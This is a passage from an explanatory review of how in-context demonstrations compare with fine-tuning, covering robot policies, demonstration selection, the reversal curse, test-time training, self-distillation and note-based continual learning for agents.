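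Giving such a policy the wrong demonstration can therefore change the task it performs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, tested a policy called RICL on simulated tasks such as putting a bottle on a rack. Each task had 20 demonstrations, and at every step the policy received the four demonstration images most similar to its current view, with the matching actions. The researchers then replaced each task's demonstrations with those of another task. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Act*, ran a similar test on a real two-armed robot, using demonstrations that showed a different object or order of steps from the written instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent.

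| Policy and tasks | Matching demonstrations | Wrong demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| RICL, 8 tasks not used in its training | 26.2 | 0.6 |
| RICL, 12 tasks used in its training | 87.9 | 1.7 |
| Any2Act, 6 tasks | 67.3 | 23.7 |

RICL almost always failed even familiar tasks when given the wrong demonstrations. Its score on unfamiliar tasks was low partly because it never succeeded at five of the eight, even with matching demonstrations.

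The way these policies were trained helps explain why they rely so heavily on demonstrations. Ren and colleagues trained Any2Act on 1.2 million recordings of about 10,000 tasks. Each training example paired two recordings of the same task, one as the demonstration and the other as the behaviour to predict. A fifth of the examples had no written instruction. During training, following the demonstration was always right. In a language model's pretraining text, it isn't always right, and a written instruction is often enough for a task the model already knows. That is why the language models in Min and colleagues' tests could still do well with randomly labelled demonstrations.

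The robot's behaviour fits this explanation. With correct demonstrations, Any2Act kept to the instructed order of steps in 96.3% of trials. With wrong ones, it did so in only 14% and 32% of trials on two tasks where the order mattered. In many of these failures, the robot probably carried out the wrong task well rather than confusing two tasks. The figures compare wrong demonstrations with correct ones, so they do not show how much worse a wrong demonstration is than none.

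### Choosing demonstrations by whether the robot succeeds

If a policy depends so much on its demonstrations, it matters which ones it gets. The usual method is to choose those that look most like the current scene. Li and colleagues compared this with choosing demonstrations by how often the robot succeeds with them:

1. Draw 60 random sets of five demonstrations from the 20 available for a task.
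2. Run the policy ten times with each set and record its success rate.
3. Estimate how much each demonstration contributes to success, and keep the best five.

The estimate in the third step is a form of linear regression,

φ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Each row of X records which demonstrations were in one set, y holds the success rates, and both are measured relative to their averages. I is the identity matrix, and λ, set to 1, keeps the estimates from becoming too extreme when the data are noisy. The scores in φ are close to the influence measure that Nguyen and Wong proposed for language models.

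The researchers then tested the chosen sets from starting positions not used for the estimates. Across 19 tasks and 760 trials per method, the policy succeeded 66.4% of the time with the best five demonstrations and 43.8% with the worst five. Choosing the five most similar demonstrations worked about as well as choosing five at random, with success rates of 55.7% and 55.5%.

All 20 demonstrations already showed the right task, so selecting among them by visual similarity added little. In a mixed collection, visual similarity can identify demonstrations of the right task if the scenes look different. When two tasks took place in the same scene, only about half of the most similar demonstrations came from the right task, no better than chance. Visual similarity is even less useful for choosing which demonstrations to borrow from another task.

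Choosing by success takes 600 trial runs per task. Testing ten random sets and keeping the best took only 100 runs and achieved about two-thirds of the gain over similarity. The advantage of choosing by success was clear with sets of three or five demonstrations but disappeared with sets of ten, because those sets overlapped much more. On seven of the tasks, the best five demonstrations still beat the full collection of 20 by 7.0 points.

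These results come from one version of one policy in simulation. Three other versions either did no better with matching demonstrations than with mismatched ones or almost never succeeded, so the researchers could not test selection on them. The tasks were also ones the policy could sometimes but not always do. Of 73 further tasks the researchers screened, only 12 qualified, and most of the rest were too hard. Selection can only help if the policy can do the task with at least some of the demonstrations.

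### Storing the steps of a task instead of its positions

Language models can also control robots by calling functions such as "grasp" and "place". A single demonstration may not help them much if the objects have moved. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra did no better after seeing a demonstration with a different layout.

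The RoboScript system turns one demonstration into written notes about the role of each object, the order of steps and how to grasp each part. A note might be to approach a handle from the left and grasp it in the middle. The system rejects notes that contain coordinates, since these would apply only to the original scene. The model then practises in a simulator and revises the notes after failures, using a diagnosis based on the simulator's data.

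After this practice, RoboScript succeeded 83.4% of the time on new scenes across 50 tasks, compared with 61.7% for the best conventional policy, which had trained on 50 demonstrations per task. Changing the scenes' appearance made almost no difference when RoboScript used GPT-6.1-Sol, even though it had practised only in the plain versions. Practice with feedback probably accounts for much of this success, so the result does not show how well notes from a single demonstration would work alone. Fang and colleagues wrote separate notes for each task, so they tested transfer to new scenes and a different robot, not to new tasks.

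## Does training on the examples carry over better than showing them?

If examples don't help in the prompt, a user could fine-tune the model on them instead. The examples would then change the model's weights, so they would affect every later query without taking up room in the prompt. But a model can often do less with a fact it learned by fine-tuning than with the same fact in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on sentences like "B's mother is A" could not say who A's son was, a failure they called the reversal curse. Models answer such questions easily when the sentence is in the prompt.

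### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. The facts were about fictional people or used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

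| Material | Question | After fine-tuning | With the material in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" | Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| Femp are more dangerous than glon | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? | Lower | Somewhat higher |
| All glon are yomp, and all troff are glon | How are troff and yomp related? | Above chance | Much higher |
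| 2,200 short articles about 110 nonsense categories | Reversals and deductions | Above chance on reversals | Moderately higher |

The first question had four options, so a score near zero is much worse than guessing. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model always chose a celebrity whose name came after the description in the training data, because it had learned which names can end a sentence. With other wrong options, it would probably have scored closer to chance.

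The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning had limits. In-context accuracy on the celebrity questions fell considerably when nonsense words replaced the names. On some tests, including deductions, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the material in its prompt than after fine-tuning. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, neither method worked well. The data were also not perfectly matched, since for the largest datasets the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents because the model did worse with very long prompts.

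In one test closer to ordinary demonstrations, the model had to learn an invented procedure for rewriting formulas, under which 3x² becomes 5x⁴. With few examples, showing them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning improved with more examples, while in-context accuracy stayed about level.

### Adding the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues also used in-context learning to improve the training data. They gave a model each sentence and had it write rephrasings and reversals, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" for "trillips are taller than zax". They also gave it the whole dataset and had it write out what followed from combining one document with the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these additions worked much better than fine-tuning on the original data alone, and in many cases better than putting the data in the prompt.

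The gain on reversals is partly by design, because the instructions for rewriting sentences included an example of a reversal. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask can't tailor the data to their questions this precisely.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that training stores information in a form suited to the training task, and that the model may be unable to use it for a sufficiently different one. Suppose a model trains on a document along with a question about it and the answer. The model may be able to answer a second question when the document is in its prompt, but this training generally doesn't teach it to answer that question without the document. For example, a model trained to answer "Who did Plato teach?" may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?" when the document is absent.

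Their alternative is to keep the original document and put it back in the prompt when a new question needs it, so nobody has to predict the questions. This helped in many of their tests, but the search always found the right document, and a real search program would sometimes miss it.

### Training on the demonstrations for one task

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make better use of its demonstrations. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used test-time training. They turned the demonstrations for each new task into a small training set, trained the model on it, and discarded the changes to the model after the task.

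With four demonstrations, A to D, one training prompt shows B, C and D and asks for A's output. Another shows A, C and D and asks for B's, and so on. Shuffling the demonstrations gives further prompts. If D is the resulting set of prompts and L is the error on each, the method looks for temporary weights

θ\* = argmin Σ L(d; θ), summed over the prompts d in D.

In practice, training on the examples takes only a few steps and adjusts a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter. The model then answers the query with the demonstrations still in its prompt.

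The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, with ten demonstrations per task.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 40.9 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 50.5 |
| Training on each input-output pair separately | 51.5 |
| Test-time training, one order of demonstrations | 55.7 |
| Test-time training, shuffled demonstrations | 57.8 |

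Training on the pairs separately was barely better than showing them. Most of the gain came from training with demonstrations in the prompt. Accuracy rose by at least 2 points on 12 tasks and fell by at least 2 points on two others. The largest drop was on evaluating logical expressions, from 85.7% to 80.4%.

On the ARC visual puzzles, the researchers also trained on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each demonstration. The score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already fine-tuned on similar puzzles, rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The higher score also relied on a vote among answers to transformed versions of each puzzle, so it does not isolate the effect of the training. Combining the method with another team's program-writing system raised the score to 61.9%, about the human average of 60.2%. These results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI's reasoning model o3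 later scored 82.8% on the same puzzles.

Akyürek and colleagues trained a single adapter on the demonstrations from all the tasks together. This lowered accuracy on ARC but raised it on BIG-Bench Hard, where training on ordering five objects also helped with ordering three. They suggest that the ARC puzzles interfered with one another because they all look alike, while BIG-Bench Hard's instructions make clear which task is which. Training on examples from several tasks can therefore cause positive or negative transfer, just as showing them can.

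### Training with notes that gradually disappear

Another method shows helpful material during training and then removes it. In Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, the material is a set of phrasebooks. The model has to translate a string of characters through five invented codes in a row without writing out the intermediate strings. During training, the prompt includes the relevant phrasebook rules, but the model trains only on predicting the translation:

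loss = −log p(y | notes, x).

Here x is the original string and y is its translation. If the rules always appear, the model comes to depend on them. The researchers left some out at random, so the model had to learn the missing rules to translate correctly. A Llama model with 3 billion weights eventually translated without any phrasebook, and it needed about a tenth as many training examples as a model trained without phrasebooks. It could also combine rules that had never appeared together in a training example.

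The method failed when the rules were incorrect. It also failed when the model could not already use phrasebooks in its prompt, which the researchers had first taught it to do by fine-tuning it on other random codes. Even with this ability, the model learned only the rules whose absence made its training answers worse. This fits the argument in *Latent learning* that weights keep what the training task requires.

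### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

Fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the new task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics substantially lowered its scores on trivia and two tests of common sense. Examples in a prompt can also interfere with other tasks, but deleting them restores the model's original behavior, as does removing an adapter.

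Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use in-context learning to reduce the damage from permanent changes. They run the model with and without a demonstration in its prompt. The model without the demonstration writes a response, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the model with the demonstration. Each token y in effect earns the reward

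r = log[p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)],

where x is the request, c is the demonstration, and both probabilities also depend on the response so far. A token with a probability of 0.6 with the demonstration and 0.2 without it has a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, so training makes it more likely.

A model shown a demonstration is a good source of training signals if it answers correctly without changing its behaviour more than necessary. On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B was right 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. The perfect score is weak evidence of transfer, because each demonstration was a correct response to the same request. The demonstration changed the model's output probabilities about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning did (0.68 against 1.26 on the same scale). When the researchers trained a model on three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved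 the earlier skills, but with ordinary fine-tuning the model got worse at each skill once training on the next began.

Later work supports the method but qualifies the explanation. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a related method learned new tasks better than ordinary fine-tuning in four models, without a larger loss of general ability. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), Zuin, Huet and colleagues ran 1,200 training experiments on two models. When a task contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, training on text written with the demonstration in the prompt worked much better than training on text written without it, with almost the same loss of general ability. So a model's own unaided attempts are not always the best training text, perhaps because they seldom contain the new behaviour.

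In a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposed more generally that if a model can tell from its context which task it is doing, training can adjust the weights relevant to that task and leave the others alone. In-context learning would then help protect old skills even when the aim is to change the weights.

### Can notes and long prompts replace changes to the weights?

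An agent that works for months needs to keep learning without losing what it already knows, which is called continual learning. Some people think long prompts and written notes will be enough. After each task, the agent would add a few short notes that stay in its prompt permanently and save detailed records in files it can search. Suppose the prompt holds 1 million tokens and each task needs half of that. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, the other half would fill up in 50 days. It would take much longer to fill if the notes mostly pointed to files. A newer model could also take over the notes and shorten them, whereas changes to the old model's weights might have to be made again.

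Today's agents often write poor lessons, but developers could train them to write better ones by rewarding an agent according to how well a fresh copy of it performs later tasks using those lessons. Including unrelated tasks would teach the copy when to ignore a lesson.

McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, object that an agent can't reread a lifetime of notes every time it acts. Ordinary attention stores an entry for every token, so the memory and computation it needs keep growing. Discarding entries can lose essential information. Suppose the text sets x to 5, then y to x + 5, then x to 3, and then z to y + x. Then z is 13, but a model that has dropped the third step would get 15.

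They argue for parametric attention, which replaces the growing store with a fixed set of numbers θ that the model updates as it reads:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − β∇L(θₜ₋₁; kₜ, vₜ).

Attention uses the key kₜ to find a token and retrieves the token's value vₜ. L is the error in predicting the value from the key, and the step size β controls how much each token changes the memory.

The arithmetic example doesn't rule out notes, since an agent could write down the current values, x = 3 and y = 10, and discard the steps. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of fixed memory can overwrite old information or take a lot of computation to update, and that most tests have used models with at most about 8 billion weights. In Li and colleagues' analysis, linear attention, the simplest version, blends the rules of different tasks.

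More elaborate versions may keep tasks apart better. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test of Hope, a design in which some weights keep changing during use, at different speeds. Models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in the prompt. With ordinary in-context learning, they lost the first language after being given the second. A version of Hope with three levels of memory did nearly as well as a model that had to learn only one language.

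#### New information and new concepts

A deeper objection to relying on notes is that they can supply information but not understanding. Suppose a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication. But it has a fixed number of layers to process the textbook before writing each token, and its weights don't change between tokens. A human student would spend weeks on the early chapters, and that study would change their brain before they read the later ones. On this view, adding the model's own notes only gives it more text to process with the same weights.

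The best reply is that writing gives the model more steps of computation. It can work out an idea over many tokens, then write an explanation that its early layers can process quickly. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations and to try another when one fails. The disagreement is therefore about whether any text can make a whole system of new concepts usable that quickly. The linear algebra test would be good evidence, but so far it is a thought experiment. Many jobs would not require learning a whole new system of concepts, because the model already knows the field and needs only the facts and habits of one workplace.

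Zhu and colleagues' experiment offers some support to both sides. Phrasebooks in the prompt did not help their model until fine-tuning taught it how to use them. After that, it could apply completely new phrasebooks from the prompt with no further change to its weights.

Changing the weights during use has practical drawbacks that notes avoid. If every user has a different version of the model, a company can't process their requests together as efficiently. Chan also points out that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single fixed model, so test results could stop being valid if the model keeps learning.
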